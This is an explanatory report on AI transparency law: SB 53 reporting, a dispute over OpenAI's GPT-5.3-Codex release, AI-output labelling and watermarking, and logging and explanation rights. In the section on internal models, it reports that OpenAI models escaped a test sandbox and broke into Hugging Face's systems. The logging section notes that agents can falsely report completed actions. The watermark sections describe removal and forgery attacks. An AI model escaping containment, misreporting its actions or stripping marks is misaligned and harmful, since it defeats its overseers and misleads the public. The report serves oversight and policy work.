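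The laws leave large developers to define "substantial modification" in their frameworks, so the sixth step needs a rule for it. A workable rule would require a new report if an update raises any dangerous-capability score by more than 5 percentage points, adds a new type of output or tool, lets the model work unsupervised for much longer, or removes a safeguard. The company has to compare each update with the last version that had a report. If it compares each monthly update only with the one before, ten updates of 3 points each could raise a score from 20% to 50% without triggering a report.

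### One system card against the list

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as its first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement as saying that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking a precautionary approach. OpenAI's system card came out with the model. The table sets five of SB 53's requirements beside the card and the company's statements about the release:

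| Requirement | What OpenAI provided | Clear or vague |
|---|---|---|
| Publication by the release date | A system card released with the model | Clear |
| Intended uses | Coding, as an agent that can run with or without internet access | Clear |
| Restrictions on use | Lists of allowed or blocked websites that users can set; advice to limit access to trusted domains; vetted access to advanced cyber capabilities | Partly vague, because advice to users is not a condition of use |
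| Risk assessments and results | A "high" rating for cybersecurity; a finding that the model did not show long-range autonomy | Clear on the rating; vague on autonomy, where the finding relies on indirect tests and expert judgement |
| Other steps under the framework | Safety training, automated monitoring and enforcement against misuse | Vague on whether the framework required more |

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It relied on the tests it had and concluded that further safeguards were unnecessary. The company responded to a similar doubt about hacking in the opposite way, adding safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability.

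### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged within days that the release broke SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

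OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It had explained this reading in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

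The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so as of 10 February 2026 there was no official finding either way.

OpenAI may well be right about what it meant, but outsiders have little reason to trust an interpretation that a company makes in its own favour in the same document that announces the release. The system card's explanation is also legally awkward for OpenAI. If the explanation changed the framework, SB 53 required the company to publish the new version with a justification. If it only interpreted the framework, the original wording still applied, and a court could read it differently. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework a week before the release.

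### Commitments that companies word themselves

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company must adopt a safety plan of its choice and describe it honestly, and it can change the plan when it likes. This freedom also creates a bad incentive. The attorney general can more easily prove that a company broke a promise if the promise is precise, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less.

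Companies have been promising less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as their models approached certain danger levels. This shows that SB 53 did not prevent the retreat, but not that the law caused it, since competition would push companies in the same direction.

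The argument for letting companies word their own frameworks is that the technology changes too fast for legislators. A statute that listed the right hacking tests in 2024 would be useless now. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for this reason, and adds that the mandate holds developers to their safety commitments. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework risked bad publicity but no penalty under a frontier safety law. The Midas Project could point to a specific legal duty only because OpenAI had put a clear promise in writing.

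This is a good argument against writing tests into a statute, but a regulator could update minimum standards without new legislation. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders, asking them to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published the letter. The group's own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would have developers keep writing frameworks while a federal regulator set minimum standards for them. The regulator would draw on companies' best practices and could never let the level of safety fall.

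Under that plan, companies could no longer weaken their earlier promises below a level the regulator had adopted. Its weakness is that the regulator would need enough experts to judge tests that only a few companies know how to run. Companies might also hesitate to publish their strongest practices for fear that those practices would become compulsory. New York could try a modest version sooner by using its rulemaking power to define "in detail".

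### Models that only the developer uses

The transparency report is due when a model becomes available to others, but developers first use their best models internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien et al.) notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

Such models can do harm before anyone releases them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including one it had not released, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. It did not have to publish a transparency report for the unreleased model, because it had not deployed that model.

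The laws address this mainly by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. If summaries are due every three months, a company could start using a model, find it dangerous and announce it to the public between two filings. The summaries also cover only "any assessment" the company has made. If the framework requires an assessment only before release, the state might learn nothing about months of earlier use. A framework should therefore require an assessment before a model gets access to the company's code or training systems, and the summary should report what the model can do, what staff use it for, and who can stop it.

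The public cannot check any of this. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the provision that exempts the summaries from California's public records law, and the New York and Illinois laws have similar exemptions. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a summary might describe a security weakness the company has not yet fixed. But it also means that only the company's own employees are likely to notice if a summary leaves something out.

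California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers. Covered employees may tell the authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, and a frontier developer may not punish them for it or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, anyone who uses the channel gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors who are not accused see the reports every quarter. In California, an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

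The whistleblower protection is narrow. Illinois defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the data team who happens to find a falsified test result would probably not qualify. The general whistleblower laws in Illinois and California still apply, but California's protects reports of lawbreaking, and a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. New York's original act had a whistleblower section, but the amended act has none.

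### Disclosing how AI builds new AI

Some policy groups worry most about companies using models internally for AI research. If models do much of the work of designing new models, capabilities could grow faster than regulators can revise their standards, and fewer people would understand how a new model was developed. The state laws address this only when a company identifies a catastrophic risk, so a developer could otherwise hand most of its research to AI agents without having to tell anyone.

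DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (26 October 2026) reports on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. Under the group's August plan, large developers would file confidential quarterly reports with metrics that an examiner could audit and an account of how people oversee the automated research. They would report any material change within four business days. The government would publish a yearly summary of the companies' combined figures and could order an examination if something looked wrong.

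The usefulness of the reports would depend largely on their metrics. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of control because people may review every line or none. Better measures would be the share of AI-written changes that a person reviewed before they took effect, the amount of computing that agents can use without approval, and how often monitoring stopped an agent. A company could only estimate these figures unless it gave each agent its own account and recorded who approved its work. With those records, it could calculate the figures from its logs, and an examiner could test them by sampling.

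Quarterly filings would also give the government details competitors would like to have, such as how much a company's research has sped up. Keeping the filings confidential reduces the risk that competitors will see these details, but leaves the public with only the yearly summary. With so few companies covered, even combined figures might reveal something about each of them, so the summary would probably have to be quite general.

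## Labelling AI output and telling people they face an AI

After release, a model's text, pictures and voices reach people who will never read its transparency report and may not know that AI made what they see or hear. Article 50 of the AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell these people. It applies to companies of any size, whether or not the system is high-risk.

### Who must tell whom

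Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty covers only genuine two-way exchanges. In the hiring example, a tool that reads and ranks applications never talks to applicants, so it needs no notice. If the toolmaker adds a voice agent that phones applicants to arrange interviews, the agent must disclose that it is an AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines also require the agent to say on whose behalf it is calling.

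Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read, and make it detectable as artificial. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, the marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. The guidelines exclude source code and output that only other machines will process, and give a narrow exemption for some business and industrial uses.

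The Act exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Correcting grammar or removing red-eye is exempt, but summarising a text or inserting a person into a photograph is not. Orrick's account lists blurring a face both as a standard edit and as a substantial change. Either exception is enough, so a blurring tool is probably exempt, but a provider with many such features may find it simpler to mark everything.

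Deployers must disclose deepfakes visibly or audibly. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* extends the definition to things that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic picture of an invented politician may qualify. The deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal use has no duty under the Act, but someone who regularly earns money from deepfake videos does. Disclosure in an evidently artistic or satirical work must not spoil its display or enjoyment.

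Deployers must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a weather warning on social media. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must examine the substance, so a spell-check does not count. If an editor approves an article and an AI tool then rewrites two paragraphs, the publisher can lose the exemption.

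Shops and other deployers that use AI to read people's emotions, or to sort them by biometric traits, must tell the people concerned. Each of these duties has an exception for some uses that the law authorises to fight crime.

Generators already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. This grace period did not cover chatbot notices or deployers' labels. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and many were late to organise. By March, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

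### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942 as amended by AB 853, took effect on the same day as Article 50. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. All three regimes require hidden marks, but they make different parties responsible for visible labels.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that needs a hidden mark | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
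| Who is covered | Providers of any size | Providers with over 1 million monthly users or visitors | Providers of any size |
| What the hidden mark must convey | That the content is artificial | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier | That the content is artificial, the provider's name or code, a content number |
| Visible labels | Deployers label deepfakes and some text | Providers offer users the option | Providers label content that could mislead the public |
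| Online platforms | No duty in Article 50 | From January 2027, show provenance data and do not knowingly strip it | Check files for marks and label the posts |

In California, the user decides whether to add the visible label, so someone who wants to deceive can leave it off. Providers must also offer the public a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so one violation lasting a year would cost $1.825 million. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) does not make clear whether a thousand unmarked images on one day are one violation or a thousand. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes SB 1000, a bill pending in August 2026 that would remove both the user threshold and the visible-label option.

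China requires more of platforms. A platform must label a post as AI-generated if the file's metadata identify it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform finds other traces of AI generation. The "suspected" category covers some AI content that has been stripped of its metadata, but platforms will sometimes apply it to a real photograph. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first have them accept responsibility for labelling it, and must keep records of the request for at least six months.

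### Signed metadata

Metadata are facts stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. The main standard for signed provenance metadata comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. A generator that follows the standard writes a manifest, a list of statements about which program made the file and how. It adds a hash of the content and signs the whole manifest. If someone later edits the file in software that supports C2PA, the software adds a second manifest that refers to the first.

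A reader's software can check the manifest's signature, just as an auditor checks the signature on a training record, so a convincing forgery requires somebody's signing key. But the manifest is easy to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites discard metadata when they compress an upload. The resulting file looks like one that never had a manifest.

False positives mostly occur when platforms display AI labels carelessly. Suppose a news photographer uses an AI tool to remove dust spots from a genuine picture of a war crime, and the tool records this in the manifest. A platform that shows "AI" beside every picture with such a record would cast doubt on the photograph. The manifest needs to record the type of edit, and the platform needs to show it.

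Detailed provenance data can also endanger the person who made a recording. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, complained that the second draft of the EU's code on marking addressed privacy for watermarks and logs but not for metadata. The final version tells signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata it encourages, unless the information is strictly necessary or the user asks to include it.

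### Invisible watermarks in images and audio

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the metadata disappear. In a simple scheme, a secret key randomly assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, and the generator makes each pixel one brightness level lighter for +1 or darker for −1. On a scale of 256 levels, nobody can see the change. The detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by that pixel's secret sign and averages the results.

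In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel out. If pixels typically differ from the average by 50 levels, a picture with a million pixels gives a result of about zero, with a standard error of

50 / √1,000,000 = 0.05

A marked picture gives a result of about 1, which is 20 standard errors from zero. Audio watermarks can work the same way on sound samples. Modern systems such as Google's SynthID instead train neural networks to hide and find a signal, which helps the signal survive more kinds of editing.

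Compression and added noise weaken the signal, but it is spread over so many pixels that the detector can usually still find it. Cropping or rotating the picture harms the simple scheme more, because the detector can no longer match each sign to its pixel. An attacker can also have another AI model redraw the picture, which keeps the scene but replaces the pixels.

The opposite attack is to copy a watermark onto a real photograph. A politician caught on camera could then cite the detector's result as proof that the picture is fake. A public detector helps honest users, but it also lets attackers keep altering an image until the result changes. Limiting the number of queries slows them down.

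### How a text watermark becomes a score

A text watermark goes into the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. Before choosing each token, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It then makes green tokens slightly more likely to be chosen.

Suppose the model is completing "Tomorrow will be" and gives "cold" a probability of 50%, "wet" 30% and "mild" 20%. Only "wet" is green. The generator doubles the weight of "wet" from 30 to 60, which raises the total to 130. The new probabilities are 38% for "cold", 46% for "wet" and 15% for "mild". Any of the three still makes a sensible sentence.

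A detector with the key recreates the green and red halves and counts. Ordinary text should use green tokens about half the time, so 200 tokens should contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.1. If the detector finds 130, the score is

(130 − 100) / 7.1 = 4.2

Assuming each token is an independent coin toss, about one in 75,000 passages of ordinary text would contain 130 or more green tokens. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

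A 50-token message with the same 65% share of green tokens scores only 2.1, which is weak evidence. Text is also hard to mark when the model has little choice of words. For example, a model naming the capital of France has to write "Paris", whether or not that token is green.

Paraphrasing removes the watermark by replacing the chosen words. If it disturbs half of the 200 tokens, about 50% of those will be green, along with 65% of the rest, for a total of 115 green tokens. The score falls to 2.1, which about one ordinary passage in 50 would match or exceed by chance. A company could lower its threshold to 115 to catch such text, but a university that checked 100,000 honest essays at that threshold would wrongly flag about 2,000. At the stricter threshold of 130 green tokens, it would wrongly flag only one or two but miss most of the paraphrased essays.

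### Fingerprint databases and unmarked content

A provider can also keep a fingerprint of everything it generates. A perceptual fingerprint suits pictures because it changes only slightly when the picture does, whereas the SHA-256 hashes used for training records change completely when a picture is saved in a new format. One simple version shrinks the picture to an 8 × 8 grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 bits. To check a picture, the provider computes its fingerprint and searches its database for any that differ in only a few bits.

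The provider holds this record, so nobody can remove it by editing the file. Heavy cropping or redrawing can still prevent a match, and loosening the matching rule to allow for more alteration quickly produces false matches. Suppose the database holds 10 billion fingerprints and their bits behave like coin tosses. If the provider accepts up to 5 differing bits, about one search in 220 for an unrelated picture will return a false match. If it accepts up to 10, each search will return about 100. Longer fingerprints reduce the problem, but a database of everything users have made remains a privacy risk.

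Forensic detectors look for patterns typical of AI output. They need no mark or database, so in principle they also work on content whose marks have been removed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) judges them not yet mature enough to meet Article 50's requirements. A school or court should not treat such a detector's score as proof.

### What the marking code asks of its signatories

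The Commission published this voluntary code in June 2026. It requires images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs to carry at least signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the criteria for the metadata. Text outside a file, as in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark. Fingerprints and logs are optional and never enough by themselves.

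Signatories must provide a free detector that explains which kind of mark it found and immediately deletes uploads after checking them. They may restrict the detector for loose text to experts such as researchers and fact-checkers, because its results are less reliable. This restriction protects people from false accusations but leaves ordinary readers with no way to check a suspicious article.

The European Commission's code lists the alterations that marks should survive, including screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing and recording a screen with a camera. It also requires signatories to assess attempts to copy or remove marks, but it sets no minimum score for passing. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own, so two companies could both report "high" reliability after tests of very different difficulty.

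Somebody who finds a picture online also doesn't know whose detector to use. Trying them all creates a new problem. If 100 independent detectors each wrongly flag one real picture in 1,000, the chance that at least one flags a given picture is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10%

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared detector or a public signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use.

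The code offers deployers a free EU icon built around the letters "AI", with versions for generated and modified content. Video needs the label at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the beginning.

The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026, 103 of them for the provider section. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, though Meta had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. xAI and Midjourney were not on the list. In August OpenAI was using C2PA and SynthID together and had extended them to audio, but 高 reports that it had not yet extended them to text.

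### Marking in the release pipeline

The company in the example needs to choose its marks before it runs its final tests, because a text watermark changes which words the model picks and might affect its answers. For a picture, the order of the steps matters:

generate → add watermark → convert to final format → sign metadata → deliver

If the company signs the file and then compresses it, the hash no longer matches and the signature appears invalid. If the company stores fingerprints, it should make them from the delivered version. Every update needs a new detection test, and the updated detector must still recognise content from older versions.

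Marks also get lost when one company builds on another's model. Suppose the toolmaker's product uses the company's model to write rejection letters. The toolmaker may rely on the model's watermark, but it remains responsible for its own system's output. If its software saves the letters as PDFs without signing them, it omits a layer of marking that the code requires. A 100-word letter would then have no mark at all, because it is too short for a watermark.

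An outsider can test a company's marking of AI output without the company's cooperation. A journalist could generate 100 images, run them through the company's public detector, and repeat the test with screenshots. If the detector finds all 100 originals, its true failure rate on similar images is probably below 3%. The journalist should also submit real photographs, since a detector that labels every image as AI-generated would also find all 100.

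### Why open-weight models are a hard case

When a company runs the model on its own servers, users receive only marked output, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model with software that doesn't add the mark. A text watermark is usually added by a few lines of code in the program that picks the tokens, and a user can delete those lines. A developer can try to train the mark into the weights, but further training may weaken it. Signed metadata doesn't solve the problem either, because a signing key shipped with a public model is no longer secret.

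Article 50 also applies to systems, not models. A business that turns open weights into an image app must mark its output, but a company that publishes only the weights does not have to. According to Slaughter and May (2026), the first draft of the code placed firm duties on model providers that signed it, whereas the final version only encourages them to build marking into their models. For open-source releases, the code replaces its ban on tampering with metadata with a recommendation in the documentation. WITNESS had asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models.

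Slaughter and May also ask who would be liable if someone removes a robust mark from a deepfake and spreads it online. The code does not specify this. The person who removed the mark may be anonymous, and the provider may have done everything the code requires.

California is trying to regulate open models through the websites that host them. It already requires a covered provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled the hidden marks, but this does little once thousands of people have copied the weights. From January 2027, a site that offers weights or source code for download may not knowingly make available a system that fails to place the required disclosures. It is unclear whether this covers models from developers with fewer than a million users, who have no marking duty themselves. The clause that counts each day as a new violation omits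 hosting sites, so a site that kept a noncompliant model online for a year might owe only $5,000.

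## Logging a deployed system and explaining its decisions

To find out what went wrong, a rejected applicant needs more than a notice that AI took part in the decision. Someone must have recorded what the system did, and someone must turn that record into reasons the applicant can understand. The EU's AI Act will require both for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, and several US laws create similar or narrower rights.

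### Logs, instructions and retention

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the provider chooses which fields to log. The Act sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

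A toolmaker might therefore log only a timestamp and an error code for each ranking and argue that it complied. The argument would be weak, since an employer could hardly use such a log to monitor for discrimination, but no clause specifically requires the missing fields.

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the toolmaker must also write instructions for the employer that cover the tool's purpose, expected accuracy and foreseeable risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. A description of the tool's ability to explain its output is required only "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, recommends explainability techniques for this, but the Act doesn't prescribe any. An employer could buy a tool that produces only a score, then have to give applicants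 reasons that the tool can't supply. Before buying, the employer should ask the toolmaker to explain a few sample rejections.

Both companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other law provides otherwise. If the tool runs on the toolmaker's servers, the employer may hold no logs. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, calls "our vendor logs it for us" a fragile answer, because a system often outlives the contract with the vendor.

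Six months is a short time to keep logs if someone wants to challenge a decision. An applicant over 50 who was rejected in January might not learn until September that the tool had also rejected most others in that age group. A careful employer would keep the logs until the time limit for legal claims has passed, and it also has to be able to find them. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI system in question. An auditor can test this by choosing a decision from five months ago and asking for its log by the next day.

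### Two European rights to an explanation

Deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict it. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insists that the explanation must let people effectively challenge the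 decision.

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. This right mainly concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act also covers cases where a recruiter reads an AI tool's ranking and then decides. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mostly covers decisions that the GDPR does not.

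However, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions can apply even when a person signs off on the result. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same argument could apply to a company that makes hiring software if employers nearly always follow the software's rankings, and the company might then owe applicants an explanation directly.

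It is unclear when the Article 86 right begins. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a postponement of the rules on systems such as hiring tools. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules and kept the Act's general start date of August 2026. An applicant could therefore argue that the right already applies, but the employer could answer that no tool counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

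### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. It claimed that trade secrecy protected the other details of the assessment.

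A Viennese court asked an expert what CK needed, and the expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also hand over a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice chose a less technical standard. CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

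A company cannot withhold information from a person just by claiming that it is a trade secret. The company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access whenever it would put a trade secret at risk.

This gives CK an explanation she can understand but may be unable to verify, and leaves verification to officials, who can do it only if the company kept adequate records. The words "actually applied" matter because CK had received a favourable score that did not match the refusal, and the Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the two. An employer in the same position would need to know which version of its tool produced each score.

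### American notices

US credit law has for decades required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, and failing to reach the lender's pass mark is not a sufficient reason. Under the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender can give a reason such as "length of employment" without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

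California's privacy regulator has adopted broader rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including those about lending, housing and jobs. Businesses must notify people before using the technology, let them opt out, with several exceptions, and explain the logic and the outcome in their case if they ask. Adding a human reviewer avoids the rules only if the reviewer can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

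Colorado's 2024 AI law, which would have regulated high-risk AI systems and required impact assessments, was replaced before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law drops many of the earlier law's procedural duties, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

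Colorado's new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* lists the main duties: notice before use, records kept for three years, a plain-language explanation, a chance to correct data, and meaningful human review. Holland & Knight (2026) notes accommodations for creditors, insurers and health organisations that other laws already regulate. The law also voids contract clauses that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of these tools.

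| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Mainly those a machine makes alone, with significant effects | The procedure and principles applied to their data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law | Refusals of credit, whoever or whatever made them | The principal reasons |
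| California privacy rules | Significant decisions where technology largely replaces human judgement | Notice, often an opt-out, the logic and the outcome |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consequential decisions that a tool materially influences | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |

### What a useful log contains

The log should let someone who was not there reconstruct a decision and, if necessary, repeat it. A ranking tool can do this with one entry per application. An AI agent, which might take hundreds of steps to finish a task, needs an entry for each step, linked to the entry for the previous step.

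| Field | Ranking tool | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and time | Random case number, time of ranking | Number for the task and for each step, with times |
| Version | Hashes of the model, instructions and settings; the pass mark | The same for every model involved, plus its permissions |
| Input | The application as the model received it | The request, and any memory from earlier tasks |
| Retrieved material | Job description and any examples used for comparison | A copy of every page or document the agent read |
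| Tool calls | Any outside checks and their results | Each command, its exact contents and its result |
| Output | Score, rank and displayed reasons | The final answer, and everything the agent sent or changed |
| Human intervention | Who reviewed the case, what they saw, what they changed and why | Who approved, refused or stopped each step |

The version field has to cover settings such as the pass mark as well as the model. If the employer raises the pass mark on Tuesday, identical applications from Monday and Tuesday can get different results from the same weights. The log also has to record the input "as the model received it", because processing can change an application before it reaches the model. If the software that converts CVs from PDF to text drops the column of employment dates, the applicant's original file will look complete, but the model may have scored them as having no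 work history.

An agent's mistakes often come from the material it retrieves. Suppose the employer asks an agent to look up candidates' published work. It searches for one candidate's name, opens a page about a different person with the same name, reads about a fraud conviction and lowers the score. Someone reading a log of only the application and the final score would not see the mistake. The agent's software needs to save a copy of the page rather than just the link, which might lead somewhere else a month later.

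An agent should not be able to edit its own log. The program that carries out the agent's commands should write the entries to an append-only log that the agent can't access. The program should record each command and its result separately, because an agent can report that it sent an email when the command failed.

A complete technical log can still omit what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, careless delegation or poor oversight, none of which appears in a list of inputs, outputs and model versions. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* recommends logging the changes users make. For evidence of oversight, the IAPP wants a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, rather than just an organisation chart.

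These records allow an auditor to check whether a person actually reviewed the tool's rankings. A recruiter who approved 400 rankings in an hour spent an average of nine seconds on each. If the recruiter also changed none of them, either the rankings were all good or the recruiter wasn't checking them. The auditor could find out which by adding a few deliberately wrong rankings to a test batch and seeing whether the recruiter corrects them.

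### The privacy cost

A log this detailed contains a second copy of every application, including whatever people wrote about their health, religion or family. An agent's log may also contain emails and web pages about people who never applied. The reviewer's entries are personal data too, and an employer could use them to monitor the reviewer's speed instead of checking the tool's fairness.

Article 2(7) of the AI Act keeps data protection law in force for personal data that companies process under the Act (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company must therefore justify each field of personal data it logs and each extra month it keeps that data.

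The best way to reduce the conflict is to split the log in two. The main log holds case numbers, versions, scores and reviewers' actions. A separate encrypted store holds the applications and retrieved documents, with a different key for each applicant. Staff who monitor accuracy normally need only the main log. When an investigator opens an application, a new entry records who opened it and why. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the applicant's key, so the application becomes unreadable but the chain of entries in the main log stays intact.

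Replacing names with case numbers helps but does not make the data anonymous. Three past employers and a graduation year will identify most applicants to anyone who knows them. But a company that deletes every trace of age from its records will struggle to check whether its tool rejects older people. It can store the group data it is allowed to use for bias tests separately, away from the people who make hiring decisions.

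Keeping full records for only a sample of cases would work for general monitoring but not for explanations, because nobody knows in advance which applicants will ask for one.

### One explanation, worked through

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, in which income is in tens of thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

The pass mark is 5. An applicant earns €40,000 and has missed two payments, while the average applicant earns €50,000 and has missed one:

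applicant: 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2

average: 2 × 5 − 3 × 1 = 7

A feature attribution divides the difference between these scores among the inputs:

income: 2 × (4 − 5) = −2

missed payments: −3 × (2 − 1) = −3

Together they account for the whole difference of −5. Missed payments did more damage than income.

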